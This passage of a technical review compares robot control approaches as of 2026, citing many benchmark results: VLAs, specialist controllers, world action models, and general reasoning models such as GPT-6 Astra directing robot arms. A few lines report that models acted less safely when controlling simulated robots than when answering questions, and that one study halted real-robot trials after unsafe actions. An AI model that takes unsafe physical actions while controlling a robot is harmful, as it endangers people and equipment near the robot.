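VLAs do better than small networks in most direct tests, though not on every measure. In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained the VLA π0.5 and ACT, a much smaller network, on 28 simulated tasks. π0.5 coped better when the appearance of the scene changed, while changes to the instruction hardly affected ACT. Both models had weaknesses even when nothing was changed. The researchers argue that better perception doesn't always produce reliable movement, because a VLA still learns how to act from comparatively little robot data.

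Small diffusion policies did much worse than VLAs in two other comparisons. In Zero-HLM's simulated tests, the diffusion policy completed 2.7% of tasks, while GR00T N1.7 completed 69.7% and π0.5 59.0%. The diffusion policy usually walked to the table but rarely picked up the banana. DiT4DiT, which is built on a video generator, reached 64.0%, so the advantage wasn't specific to language backbones. *RoboCasa365* (2026) trained a diffusion policy and three VLAs on 300 kitchen tasks, and the diffusion policy again came last. *RoboCasa365* attributes this to larger networks' ability to absorb more varied data. That seems plausible, although neither comparison separates the effect of size from that of pretraining.

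Specialist policies keep an advantage where a developer cares about only one task. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve policies, either on one task at a time or on many together. The single-task experts did slightly better on average, but training on many tasks at once reached a similar level with far fewer network updates. A developer with many tasks would therefore have good reason to accept slightly lower performance.

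### Replacing the VLA or running beneath it

GRAIL's pick-up policy is the best example of a controller that replaces a VLA. It turns camera images and joint readings into whole-body movement, and it needs no instruction because it performs only one task. A person chooses the goal by choosing which policy to load. That could work well at a factory station where the robot does the same thing all day. In a home, the robot would need a trained policy for every request and a way to select the right one.

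SONIC is more often the lower layer. Luo and colleagues connected it to GR00T N1.5, a VLA that received the instruction and a view of the scene. The VLA output 64 numbers that summarised the movement, along with angles for the hands, and SONIC carried out the movement. The combined system averaged a 75% success rate across five tasks. In the hardest task, the robot had to pick up a can, walk to a bin, open the lid with a foot pedal and throw the can in. It succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

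On three of the tasks, the VLA averaged 68% when it gave SONIC a compact summary and 27% when it had to specify the body's pose in detail. With detailed poses, it never completed the task with the can and the pedal. A small error in a detailed pose can make the robot lose its balance, but SONIC can turn a slightly wrong summary into a movement it learned in training.

A VLA can also learn a specialist's skill. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Policy Patches*, trained small specialist networks by reinforcement learning on physical robots to handle delicate steps such as inserting a peg. A specialist did poorly when it controlled an entire long task. When the VLA handled the earlier steps and the specialist handled only the insertion, the robot succeeded every time, but its movements were jittery. After being trained to copy ten of these successful attempts, the VLA succeeded only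 60% of the time, and it copied the jitter too.

Their method, REPAIR, asks the specialist for several possible actions instead of copying the one it happened to take. A critic scores each action, and the VLA learns from all of them with weights

w_i = exp(A_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(A_j/τ)

where A_i is the score of action i relative to the others, and a smaller τ gives more weight to the best ones. The VLA first learns from situations recorded with the specialist's help, then from situations it gets into by itself. It finally succeeded in all 30 attempts on each of six tasks, with smoother movements than the specialist's. Thirty successes out of thirty still leave room for a failure rate of up to about 10% on a given task. Jiang and colleagues then removed the specialists, leaving the VLA as the only policy on the robot.

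This evidence supports the second reading better than the first. Controllers have replaced VLAs where the goal is fixed, and elsewhere they have mostly made VLAs more capable. But the model directing a controller doesn't have to be a VLA. SONIC accepts movements from a gamepad, a person in a virtual-reality headset, and a generator that turns written prompts into motion. A world action model or a general reasoning model could also direct it. SONIC receives neither the instruction nor any view of the room, so it will carry out a harmful movement just as it would a harmless one.

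## The case that general reasoning models will direct robots themselves

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general reasoning model that it promoted for office work, web tasks and 3D design. The following week, Thijs Simonian of OpenAI's robotics staff connected the model to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference picture. Williams (2026) calls the result after five attempts "astonishingly good" in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

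Language models have helped direct robots since 2022, when Google's SayCan used one to divide a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps. Other software produced the movements until VLAs took over that part. Unlike a VLA, Astra was not trained on robot recordings. If a general model can still control an arm, robot developers may not need their own language backbone, and each new frontier model could improve robots without new robot data.

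The ability is recent. In August 2025, Ilie, Freeman and Troy of Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1, working alone, got stuck trying to connect to a robot dog. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did far worse than Astra with the same controls in Astra's first tests on RoboDojo.

A reasoning model can direct a robot in three ways. It can choose each motion itself, looking at the result before choosing the next. It can write a program for the job and revise it when it fails. Or it can divide the job into subtasks and hand them to a separate motor policy, such as a VLA or NVIDIA's GR00T 2. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports how GPT-6.1 Sol performed on the same 60 episodes of a test called SO-101 Bench under different arrangements. The model succeeded in 21 episodes when it chose each motion, in 40 when it wrote code, and in 51 when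 its code left the grasping to a VLA. The VLA alone succeeded in 32. When the model chose each motion, it also used a different harness (the software that connects a model to a robot), which may explain part of the low score.

### Choosing every motion

At each step, the model receives camera images and the robot's own readings, and replies with a target, such as a position for the left gripper and whether to close it. Conventional software then works out the joint angles and moves the arm. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a report from SenseNova and its research partners, Astra did better when it specified gripper positions than when it had to specify joint angles.

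The best-known result comes from *Astranomy*, a study that NVIDIA published in October 2026. 易 reports that Astra succeeded in 74.8% of attempts on RoboLab-120, where π0.5 had led with 28.0% in April. Each inference took 18.56 seconds on average. *LEASH* (2026) puts that at about 285 times the latency of π0.5, which implies roughly 65 milliseconds for the VLA. AMP1, a system in which Google's Gemini 4 Argon controls the arm through Python code, has since reached 85.6%. The highest-scoring trained policy on the leaderboard has 51.0%.

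RoboLab suits a general model because it tests understanding as well as movement. RoboDojo's two-armed tasks demand more precision, and Astra's results on them depend heavily on the harness. *JustRUA* (2026) changed one part of the harness at a time. Li and colleagues report most of the figures below.

| Harness for Astra | What it added | RoboDojo result |
|---|---|---|
| First evaluation | One gripper command at a time | 22.5% success (29.0 points) |
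| *JustRUA* | Full history, estimated depth, code for working out coordinates | 50.3 points |
| Auriga | Python programs and a preview of each movement | 57.7% success |
| HexaShell | 14 tools for perception, motion and robot state | 69.9% success |
| HexaShell with guidance | The same tools and a page of advice for each task | 85.0% success |
| SenseNova's test | Notes from training demonstrations, up to ten times the steps | 81.9% success |

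The best of the 40 trained policies in the first evaluation succeeded 19.3% of the time. Auriga's result is the easiest to compare with that figure, because its developers followed the leaderboard's protocol over 6,300 episodes. HexaShell's developers ran their own tests on public layouts, and *JustRUA* used only 111 episodes.

易 reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on the same tasks in the company's internal test, against 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for Astra. These are probably point scores, which give some credit for unfinished tasks, because Astra's 29.8% is close to the 29.0 points it earned in the first evaluation and well above its success rate there. Anthropic also released videos of Fable 5.2 turning a Rubik's Cube and unscrewing a bottle cap with real robots, but gave no success rates.

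### Are the scores comparable?

Reasoning models' highest scores depend largely on extra steps. When SenseNova's team allowed ten times the usual number, Astra's success rate on RoboDojo roughly tripled, so the rate must have been near 27% under the normal limit. The model often noticed a failed action and tried something else, but the normal limit cut those attempts short. Trained policies were scored under the normal limit. Simulators also usually pause while a reasoning model thinks, so a long delay doesn't lower its score.

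Trained policies have an advantage too, because most of them learned from demonstrations of the tasks in the test. SenseNova's team argues that Astra should also be allowed to study those demonstrations. Before testing, the model wrote notes, reference movements and small programs for each task, while its weights stayed fixed. On four tasks in another benchmark, this preparation raised the success rate from 70.8% to 90.8%. It helped less as the tests differed more from the demonstrations, and trained policies tend to show the same pattern.

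*Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) comes closest to comparing a general model with trained policies on equal terms. Astra received the same camera images and joint readings as eight trained policies, plus 10 to 18 key frames from one training recording of each task. Its thinking time was unlimited, but the limit on simulated time still applied. When it chose its own motions, Astra succeeded in 46.7% of 510 episodes, which is impressive for a model without robot training but below the best trained policy's 55.3%.

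General models may have a firmer lead on tasks that require memory. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), Astra succeeded in 92.1% of 800 episodes, compared with 60.8% for the best trained entry on the leaderboard. A reasoning model can keep a record of the whole episode, which many VLAs can't. According to the paper, the systems also differ in training and control software, so the gap can't be attributed to any one feature.

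### A program for a moka pot

Code-writing agents spend most of their thinking before the robot starts work. Li and colleagues explain them with a composite example, in which a simulated robot has to put a moka pot on a stove. The agent can call ready-made functions for perception, planning and control. A simplified first attempt at the grasp might be:

```
pot = segment(image, "moka pot")
target = centre(pot)
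move_gripper(target)
close_gripper()
if finger_gap() < 2:      # millimetres, so the gripper is empty
    open_gripper()
    retry()
lift(10)                  # centimetres
```

The first line is the perception call, which finds the pot in the picture. The next line chooses where to grasp, and `move_gripper` calls a planner that finds a path for the arm. After closing the gripper, the program checks the gap between the fingers. If there is no gap, the gripper is empty, and the program tries again.

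In the example, the fingers close beside the handle. The retry doesn't help, because the program aims at the same wrong point each time. The agent looks at the pictures from just before and after the grasp, rereads its code, and finds that the code aimed at the centre of the whole pot. It changes the target to the handle and runs the program from 50 starting positions. Once the robot lifts the pot from most of them, the agent saves a note about the mistake and the fix, which agents working on other tasks can read.

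A program can retry at the robot's speed when a pot slips, but if the program has the robot gripping the pot in the wrong place, the model has to rewrite it. In a simulated test of 57 tasks, a system called VLCP succeeded in 35.1% of attempts when the model could rewrite its program during the attempt, and in 3.5% when it could write the program only once. The program received fresh sensor readings in both cases.

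The agent also needs a reliable way to tell whether the robot has succeeded. A robot can lift the pot and still fail to set it upright on the burner. When Li and colleagues reviewed automatic judges, the best of 13 VLM-based detectors reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.77 at telling success from failure, where guessing would give 0.5. An agent with a poor judge may save a bad repair and reuse it.

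NVIDIA's ASPIRE follows much the same process as the moka-pot example. It records each call with images from before and after, tests repairs, and keeps the successful ones in a library. On LIBERO-PRO, which changes the positions and goals in LIBERO's tasks, the recording engine and library together raised success from 14% to 62%. ASPIRE reached 99% on 80 tasks when the developers switched to GPT-6 Astra, according to ifeng's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026).

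The published comparison with VLAs on this benchmark is misleading. VLAs scored between 0% and 1% when the goal changed, but the benchmark's code took the instruction from a file name that still described the old goal, so the VLAs lost marks for following the instruction they were given. With the correct instruction, one version of π0.5 scored between 11.2% and 60.6%, depending on the group of tasks. ASPIRE also practised on each task, from starting positions that weren't in the test. Its lead is probably real, but much smaller than first reported.

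### Reliability in narrow industrial jobs

In many industrial jobs, the robot and workspace stay the same, but packages arrive at odd angles or cables bend differently each time. In *I changed my mind about world models*, Lorica (2026) thinks code-writing agents fit these jobs well because they can change one faulty part of a program without retraining a whole network. In one benchmark, Graph-as-Policy, a system from Ken Goldberg's group, performed nearly as well as a program that robotics experts had built.

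Ambi Robotics has tried agents on working machines in its customers' warehouses. The agents analysed 500 production events and developed three possible fixes in about ten hours. Ambi tested them for ten days. Two slowed the robots down, but the third raised throughput by 4.2 packages an hour, and the company installed it on 30% of its US fleet. This is evidence that agents can make engineering cheaper, but they were improving an existing system, and Ambi needed a real trial to find out which fixes worked.

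ACE-CaP-0 better shows how reliable new programs are. Claude Opus 5.5 developed programs for eight tasks on two real arms, with people helping to reset the scene at most ten times per task. The programs then ran without the model, and EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) reports a success rate of 92.1%. That rate is excellent for a laboratory but would be poor in a factory. A loading station on a BMW line has a 37-second cycle, according to Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), and a robot that kept up with it at 92.1% would fail about eight times an hour. The ACE-CaP-0 programs were also slower than that, taking between one and just over two minutes per run.

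The same project shows why the agent needs to work on the real robot. When the model developed a program for plugging in a charger only in simulation, the program failed every real trial because the robot couldn't grasp the plug properly. A program the model developed on the real robot, with simulation as an aid, succeeded every time. Even long development isn't always enough. In a project called PyRUA-REAL, agents first succeeded at storing blocks after about 1.5 hours, but after 240 hours they still had no independent program for inserting an Ethernet cable.

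### A reasoning model above GR00T 2

A reasoning model can direct GR00T 2 through a programming interface. Docca explains that AI agents can use this interface to run the robot's skills in sequence and recover from errors. For example, the reasoning model might send an instruction to put a gear on a peg, check the result, and repeat the instruction if the gear has fallen off.

NVIDIA tested this on repeated assembly of three kinds of toy, with 100 attempts at each. 易 reports that GR00T 2 succeeded 71 to 84 times per toy on its own, and 97 or 98 times with the reasoning model directing it. The reasoning model can also call other tools when a part drops, so it does more than improve the order of steps. Because the toys were the same each time, this is a good test of repeatability but gives little evidence about unfamiliar jobs.

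The upper model can also supervise each movement. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the robotics company Galbot had π0.5 propose action chunks, which Astra accepted or corrected. Together, the two models succeeded in 48% of attempts on a selection of RoboDojo tasks. Over 50 episodes, they used 625 million tokens, compared with 1.13 billion when Astra controlled the robot directly. Huxiu reports that success rose from 5.83% to 25.83% with the same kind of supervision, without new robot data or retraining.

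Handing over subtasks can fail because a skill may work only from starting positions like those in its training recordings. In a study of VLA skills on long household tasks, one picking skill succeeded in 96.5% of isolated tests, but agents that chained skills completed an average of 19.5% of their planned steps. BATON, another system in Li and colleagues' survey, checks the wrist-camera image before starting each skill and restores the scene if the previous step has disturbed it. With the same VLA and coding model, it raised success on a set of memory tasks from 23.1% to 63.5%.

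### Latency, touch and precise contact

Critics say these models are too slow for the physical world. Williams quotes Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, who doesn't expect Astra to take over robotics because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes. It is also too large to run on a robot, which would need a small local model in case the internet connection failed.

The figures support Shen. Galbot's simulated humanoid needed 250 model calls, averaging 39.86 seconds each, for 30 seconds of walking and similar movement. The calls took about two and three-quarter hours in total, and the simulator had to keep stopping for them, whereas a real robot would have fallen over. In one test with a real arm, putting a pen in a holder took four hours and cost \$55, according to Huxiu.

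But the reasoning model doesn't have to run as fast as the robot's motor control. On the Unitree G1, a lighter version of GR00T 2 predicts an action in about 124 milliseconds, and a whole-body controller keeps the robot balanced at a higher rate. The reasoning model can take 20 seconds to plan the next subtask if the robot can wait safely. A finished program can avoid the delay altogether. On one RoboDojo task, a system called RAX spent 17 minutes generating actions while its agent was exploring, but about six seconds once the agent's program took over.

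Agents seem to switch methods when time matters. Embodied First Exam, a test in Li and colleagues' survey, lets an agent control a robot directly, write a program or train a policy. Agents used direct control in 61% of attempts when the simulation paused between requests, but used a program in 97% when it kept running. This is strong evidence against the latency objection, but it also implies that direct control, the method used in the most striking demonstrations, is the least practical of the three.

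General reasoning models have more trouble with tasks that need precise contact. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that in an early trial, Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two. Cameras don't show how hard a gripper is pressing, and a model that gets a new image only every few seconds can't correct a peg as it begins to jam.

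Some of this weakness comes from missing sensors. In the FORCA experiment, Claude Fable 5 wrote programs for a real arm with and without force readings. With the readings, the robot succeeded in all 10 trials at both opening a drawer and turning a door handle. Without them, it opened the drawer in 4 trials and turned the handle in 1. Better models also help. With ASPIRE, success at a simulated nut-assembly task rose from 9% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% with Opus 5.5, while the robot and its controls stayed the same.

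Soft objects and crowded spaces remain difficult even for the newest models. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested models on ten tasks with a simulated G1 humanoid. The models had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code they wrote. GPT-6.2 Astra led with 71.0 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5. Every model could walk the robot to a goal, but in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

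Retries are also riskier on physical robots. Astra succeeded more often in simulation by taking extra steps, but SenseNova's team found that safety and mechanical limits prevented this on a real robot. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* had to stop its real-robot trials because of unsafe actions.

### What would be left for the VLA

If a reasoning model above the motor policy interprets words and objects better than a small VLM does, the main argument for giving the policy a language backbone mostly no longer applies. The policy then only has to carry out short, concrete requests, which a world action model, a program or, for some jobs, a controller trained in simulation can do.

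In EBench, Astra succeeded in 53.0% of episodes when it could call π0.5 and in 56.0% when it could call the world action model InternW0. Each figure comes from 510 episodes, so the three-point gap could easily be due to chance. With Astra directing the motor policy, it seems to have mattered little whether that policy had a language backbone or a video backbone. If so, a developer could choose the lower network for its speed, price or dexterity, and would have no special reason to prefer a VLA.

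VLAs would still have a place, however, because they are good motor policies and several of the best pairings with reasoning models use one. Lorica thinks a VLA might still be the best choice for some manipulation skills. But pairing a reasoning model with a separate motor policy makes VLAs replaceable, and what replaces them depends on whether robots can learn movement more cheaply from video models or simulation.

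Either way, a language model would still interpret what people want and choose the robot's next goal, though if the robot runs a finished program, the model does this only beforehand. This would not guarantee that the model behaves well. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) found in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* that Claude models were much less safe when controlling a simulated robot than when answering questions about the same situations.

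## What controlled comparisons show about the choice of backbone

When DreamZero outperforms π0.5, its video backbone is only one possible reason. DreamZero is also about four times as large and learned to predict future images as well as actions, while π0.5 had earlier training on other robot recordings. In 2026, several teams held some of these factors fixed and varied the others. They found that pretraining helps a great deal, and that learning to predict what happens next often helps too. There is much less evidence that a video generator is a better starting point than a VLM.

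### The Huawei robustness study

In March, a team led by Huawei compared existing VLAs and world action models in disturbed scenes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?*, used LIBERO-Plus and a test of their own, RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, which applies the same seven kinds of disturbance to RoboTwin's 50 two-armed tasks. Each kind of model won once. These are the success rates, in per cent, of the VLA π0.5 and the leading world action model on each benchmark:

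| Condition | RoboTwin 2.0-Plus: π0.5 | RoboTwin 2.0-Plus: LingBot-VA | LIBERO-Plus: π0.5 | LIBERO-Plus: Cosmos Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 78.4 | 92.1 | 96.9 | 98.5 |
| Camera moved | 45.6 | 28.9 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| Different starting pose | 27.6 | 36.2 | 77.5 | 63.3 |
| Reworded instruction | 74.4 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| Lighting | 49.6 | 89.0 | 96.9 | 96.5 |
| Background | 71.7 | 91.3 | 94.6 | 88.9 |
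| Image noise | 64.9 | 80.9 | 89.7 | 92.7 |
| Object layout | 56.8 | 87.9 | 85.7 | 82.2 |
| Overall | 58.6 | 74.2 | 85.7 | 82.2 |

LingBot-VA outperformed π0.5 on RoboTwin mostly because it was better at the tasks themselves, and it was only slightly better at coping with change. The benchmark's overall figures include the undisturbed scenes, where LingBot-VA was already 13.7 points ahead. Averaged over the seven disturbances, its success rate fell by 20.5 points and π0.5's by 22.6.

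Which model held up better depended on what changed. New lighting lowered π0.5's score by 29 points and LingBot-VA's by only three, while moving the camera lowered π0.5's by 33 and LingBot-VA's by 63. Zhang and colleagues conclude that video pretraining helps with noise, lighting and layout but has limited benefit when the geometry of the scene changes. On LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 and Cosmos Policy differ most when the robot's starting pose changes and hardly at all when the lighting does.

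The models were also trained on very different data. LingBot-VA learned from about 16,000 hours of recordings from several kinds of robot before being adapted to RoboTwin. π0.5 had its own mixture of robot and web data. Cosmos Policy's only robot training was on demonstrations of the test tasks, yet it came within 3.5 points of π0.5. This result is the study's best evidence for video backbones because it suggests that video pretraining can replace much of the robot data.

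Fine-tuning also differed. The Huawei team adapted π0.5 to RoboTwin themselves, using 27,500 recordings, but tested LingBot-VA as its developers had released it. They left out DreamZero because retraining it would have cost too much. The software can change a score too. When Zhang and colleagues reran π0 on LIBERO-Plus with its original code, it scored 69.4% overall, compared with 53.6% in the published results. That 15.8-point difference is as large as LingBot-VA's lead over π0.5. With the camera moved, where π0 had done so badly before, it scored 61.0%. LingBot-VA's robustness also depends on the benchmark, since it scored only 35.1% on LIBERO-Plus when Zhao and colleagues tested it.

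The study includes two hybrids, MOTUS and VLA-JEPA. MOTUS has a video generator but produces its actions through a separate VLM. It scored 71.5% on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, and 85.0% when the arms started from a different pose, far above the others. X-VLA, an ordinary VLA, scored 65.2% from new poses and 65.6% from the usual ones, so this kind of robustness doesn't require a video backbone. VLA-JEPA, the VLM-based policy that learns to predict future features, scored 77.9% on LIBERO-Plus. That was below π0.5 and both world action models tested there, although Zhang and colleagues describe the hybrids as falling between the two families.

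### Three choices that usually come together

Yu and colleagues designed their October study to separate what the Huawei comparison could not. They argue that the debate mixes up three choices: which pretrained model the policy starts from, what it learns from recordings of the future, and which parts stay in use when the robot runs. An ordinary VLA learns only from the recorded actions. A world action model adds a loss for generating future images or video:

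L_VLA = L_act

L_WAM = L_act + λ_G · L_G

L_act is the flow-matching loss on actions, L_G is the generation loss, and λ_G sets its weight. Yu and colleagues replace L_G with a loss for predicting features, much as JEPA-WAM does, and call the result a Just Action Model (JAM):

L_JAM = L_act + λ_F · L_F

L_F = average over k and n of [ 1 − cos(ĝ_{k,n}, sg[g_{k,n}]) ]

Here g_{k,n} is a vector that a frozen network computes for patch n of the recorded frames at moment k, and ĝ_{k,n} is the policy's prediction of it from the current image. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, so a perfect prediction has a loss of zero. The stop-gradient operator, sg, keeps the target fixed. After training, the developers discard the part that makes the predictions, and the robot runs only the backbone and the action expert.

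The main tests start from two existing policies, FastWAM and ImageWAM. FastWAM is built on the video generator Wan2.2, and ImageWAM on part of Ovis-U1, a model that generates and edits still images. Neither generates pictures while the robot is running. Yu and colleagues kept each policy's architecture, robot data, optimiser and number of training steps the same and changed only what it learned to predict. The success rates on LIBERO-Plus, in per cent, were:

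| What the policy predicts besides actions | FastWAM's architecture | ImageWAM's architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.55 | 61.35 |
| Future images, by generating them | 55.31 | 65.27 |
| Features of the current frame | 44.62 | 69.65 |
| Future features from a pretrained copy of the backbone | 55.58 | 79.95 |
| Future features from an untrained copy | 58.63 | 72.51 |
| Future features from the image compressor | 64.54 | 76.43 |

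Learning to generate video improved FastWAM by almost ten points, so the future loss matters. Predicting features worked practically as well as generating video when its targets came from the pretrained copy of Wan2.2. It was 9.2 points better when they came from the image compressor, the small network that turns frames into latents before Wan2.2 processes them.

That lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Across 1,506 tasks with one attempt each, its 95% confidence interval is 6.8 to 11.7 points, and three separate training runs scored between 64.3% and 65.0%. The 64.54% score is slightly inflated, because Yu and colleagues used the same benchmark to pick the best target. With half as many training steps, however, the version with pretrained Wan2.2 targets scored 48.47%, well below FastWAM's 55.25%.

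Even the untrained copy, whose random weights contain no knowledge of the world, turns different pictures into different features. To predict those features, the policy has to work out what the scene will look like, and doing so seems to be what helps, which would explain an otherwise odd result.

Some generator-based policies may not need to predict the future. ImageWAM's architecture gained 8.3 points just from predicting features of the current frame. *GenPA* (2026) reports strong control from an image generator without future prediction, and found that learning to estimate depth in the current image was a simple and effective addition. FastWAM's architecture gained nothing from predicting features of the current frame, so the benefit seems to depend on the model.

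### A near-tie between two kinds of backbone

Yu and colleagues then trained policies on other kinds of backbone. One was Qwen3.5-2B, a VLM. Another was DINOv2-L, an image encoder that has never learned from text. Together with the earlier results, these give the following LIBERO-Plus scores, in per cent:

| Backbone | Type | Actions only | With future features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | Vision-language model | 77.03 | 81.14 |
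| Ovis-U1 | Image generator | 61.35 | 79.95 |
| DINOv2-L | Image encoder | 68.26 | 70.39 |
| Wan2.2 | Video generator | 45.55 | 64.54 |

The VLM's lead over Ovis-U1 in the last column is 18 tasks out of 1,506, which is too few to pick a winner. The other column is more surprising, because without a future loss the VLM was almost 16 points ahead of Ovis-U1 and more than 31 ahead of Wan2.2. The generators caught up, fully or partly, only when they also learned to predict the future. If video pretraining had already taught Wan2.2 what a robot needs to know about movement, it would probably have done better from action data alone.

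Yu and colleagues warn that this comparison can't isolate the effect of pretraining because the architectures differ. The Qwen policy has 3.6 billion parameters, including an action expert that starts with weights copied from the VLM, while the part of Ovis-U1 used as a backbone has 1.13 billion. Qwen also processes the two camera views separately, while Ovis-U1 receives them joined into one image. Any of these differences could raise or lower a score by a few points.

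The near-tie also involves an image generator, whereas DreamZero and GR00T 2 use video generators. On LIBERO-Plus, the video generator Wan2.2 was 16.6 points behind Qwen, the VLM, even with the best future loss. When the camera moved, Wan2.2 succeeded in only 25.4% of tasks, compared with 80.8% for Qwen. On RoboTwin 2.0, Wan2.2 did slightly better than Qwen, with 91.4% against 89.8%, but a policy built on FLUX.2, another image generator, reached 93.1%.

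Even when the instructions were reworded, the VLM, Qwen, did worst, succeeding in 71.7% of tasks, compared with 84.8% for Ovis-U1 and 92.6% for Wan2.2. This is only weak evidence against the claim that VLMs are better at following instructions, because a policy can pass this test while largely ignoring the words, as earlier models did.

Pretraining made a large difference. When Yu and colleagues gave Wan2.2 random weights instead of pretrained ones, success on ordinary LIBERO fell from 97.65% to 84.40% with random targets, and from 97.45% to 71.15% with pretrained targets. *TAPESTRY* (2026), which uses one video backbone to generate both video and actions, reports a 13% success rate when trained from scratch. A variant that generates both video and actions when run on the robot reached 78%, but it may differ in more than its starting weights.

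So video pretraining is much better than none, but these tests don't compare it with language pretraining. *TAPESTRY* also reports 0% without the video loss, whereas FastWAM still scored 95.25% on LIBERO without it. FastWAM has a separate action expert, while *TAPESTRY* passes actions through the video network itself. A network that has only handled video may need the video task to stay useful when actions go through it.

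### Swapping the backbone in VLANeXt

In a more direct comparison, Wu and colleagues replaced the 2-billion-parameter VLM (Qwen3-VL) in their own VLA, VLANeXt, with the 5-billion-parameter Wan2.2 and kept everything else as similar as they could. On LIBERO, the VLM version scored 97.4%. The Wan2.2 version scored 95.6% when it learned only from actions, and 98.2% when it also learned to generate video.

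The pattern partly matches the Just Action Model study. In both, the video backbone did worse than the VLM when neither had a future loss, and it improved with one. On ordinary LIBERO, Yu and colleagues' best Wan2.2 policy also scored slightly higher than their VLM policy (98.2% versus 96.6%), but it stayed well behind on the harder LIBERO-Plus. The 98.2% came from a version whose action network had no access to the future video. When Wu and colleagues gave it access, the score was 97.6%. Predicting the video seems to have helped by improving training rather than by giving the robot a plan to follow.

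A VLM can close the same gap in other ways, so the swap doesn't show that a video backbone is better. The original VLM version reached 97.7% with a future-feature loss, and 98.4% with a 4-billion-parameter VLM and no future loss. These scores are all so close to the maximum that a few chance failures could change their order. Wu and colleagues did not report results for the video version on LIBERO-Plus.

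They did compare VLMs with one another, using an earlier version of the model and one group of tasks. PaliGemma, the VLM from which π0 started, scored 18.9%, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 64.8%. That 46-point gap between two VLMs is far larger than most of the gaps between VLAs and world action models. The result of comparing one VLM with one video generator may therefore depend mostly on the choice of VLM.

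VLMs can rank differently on physical robots than in simulation. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) compared PaliGemma2, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 with the same type of action expert. Gemma 4 did well on more structured tasks, but PaliGemma2 was the only one of the three that ever folded a shirt. Larger backbones were not consistently better. The developers chose PaliGemma2, whose predecessor had done worst in VLANeXt's simulated test.

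### What changed between the two Cosmos 3 checkpoints

NVIDIA's technical report *Cosmos 3* (2026) compares two policies that NVIDIA trained on DROID with the same recipe, model size, data and computing budget. They differed only in the starting checkpoint, a saved state of the model. On RoboLab, the policy from the first checkpoint succeeded in 28.1% of attempts, and the policy from the second in 36.8%. With 1,200 attempts per policy, the gap is too large to be luck in the tests, but it could partly reflect luck in training, because NVIDIA reports only one training run from each checkpoint.

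Both checkpoints in this test have the same architecture, so the result can't be "clear evidence" of an improvement from the architecture, as NVIDIA tells developers on its website. The first checkpoint had learned to generate images, video and sound, but had seen no action data. The second was the same model after further training on 2.4 trillion tokens. About a quarter of that stage was devoted to actions, from robots, vehicles, moving cameras and people's hands. It also included 74.7 million selected video clips, many of them of robots, driving and human activity. Compute was equal only in the final training on DROID, so the second policy had more training overall.

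The technical report credits the varied action data, which is a better explanation. Even that is not certain, because the extra video was added at the same time. The test is good evidence that an extra training stage on physical tasks helps a world model. A VLA developer could add such a stage too, and π0.5's training on many robots already does something similar.

The first checkpoint's score is better evidence about the backbone. It was 28.1%, about the same as π0.5's 28.0%, although the checkpoint's only robot training was on DROID. As with Cosmos Policy in the Huawei study, video pretraining may have taken the place of a large collection of robot recordings. But the Cosmos model has 16 billion parameters, several times as many as π0.5, and it isn't a pure video backbone. Part of it is a reasoning network that NVIDIA froze during the first stage to preserve its understanding of language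 and images.

More training on the target task also reduced the second checkpoint's advantage. In a separate test on ten long LIBERO tasks, the policy from the second checkpoint scored 91.4% after 1,000 training steps, compared with 73.8% for the policy from the first. After 2,000 steps, the scores were 97.4% and 95.2%. The choice of checkpoint might not matter much for a developer with plenty of recordings of one job.

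The policy from the second checkpoint does not always beat π0.5 either. *LADDER* (2026) tested the two public DROID policies on RoboLab-Long, a set of longer tasks in the same simulator. π0.5 succeeded in 19.6% of them and the Cosmos policy in 11.1%. When another program divided the job into steps, π0.5's success rate rose to 29.0% and the Cosmos policy's to 25.6%, so π0.5's advantage probably came partly from keeping track of a long task rather than from the individual movements.

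### What simulated benchmarks leave out

Nearly all of these comparisons took place in simulation, which can give some indication of how policies will perform on real robots. Kadam and Parsa describe SimplerEnv, whose developers built simulated copies of two real robot set-ups and found that policies' scores in the copies correlated strongly with their real results. But the developers had tuned those copies to match particular robots, so the correlation is little evidence that scores on LIBERO or RoboTwin predict real results.

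The benchmarks are weakest on the claims that matter most to advocates of video backbones. LIBERO-Plus changes the lighting or the camera but uses tasks from the training set, so it doesn't test whether a robot could untie a shoelace without having seen a demonstration. Its objects are mostly rigid, which leaves out much of what a video generator might have learned about cloth and liquids. A simulator can also be paused while a slow model runs. In the RoboTwin test, LingBot-VA ran more slowly than it would when controlling a real robot, because it used 25 denoising steps for video and 50 for actions, while its real-world setting uses three and five respectively.

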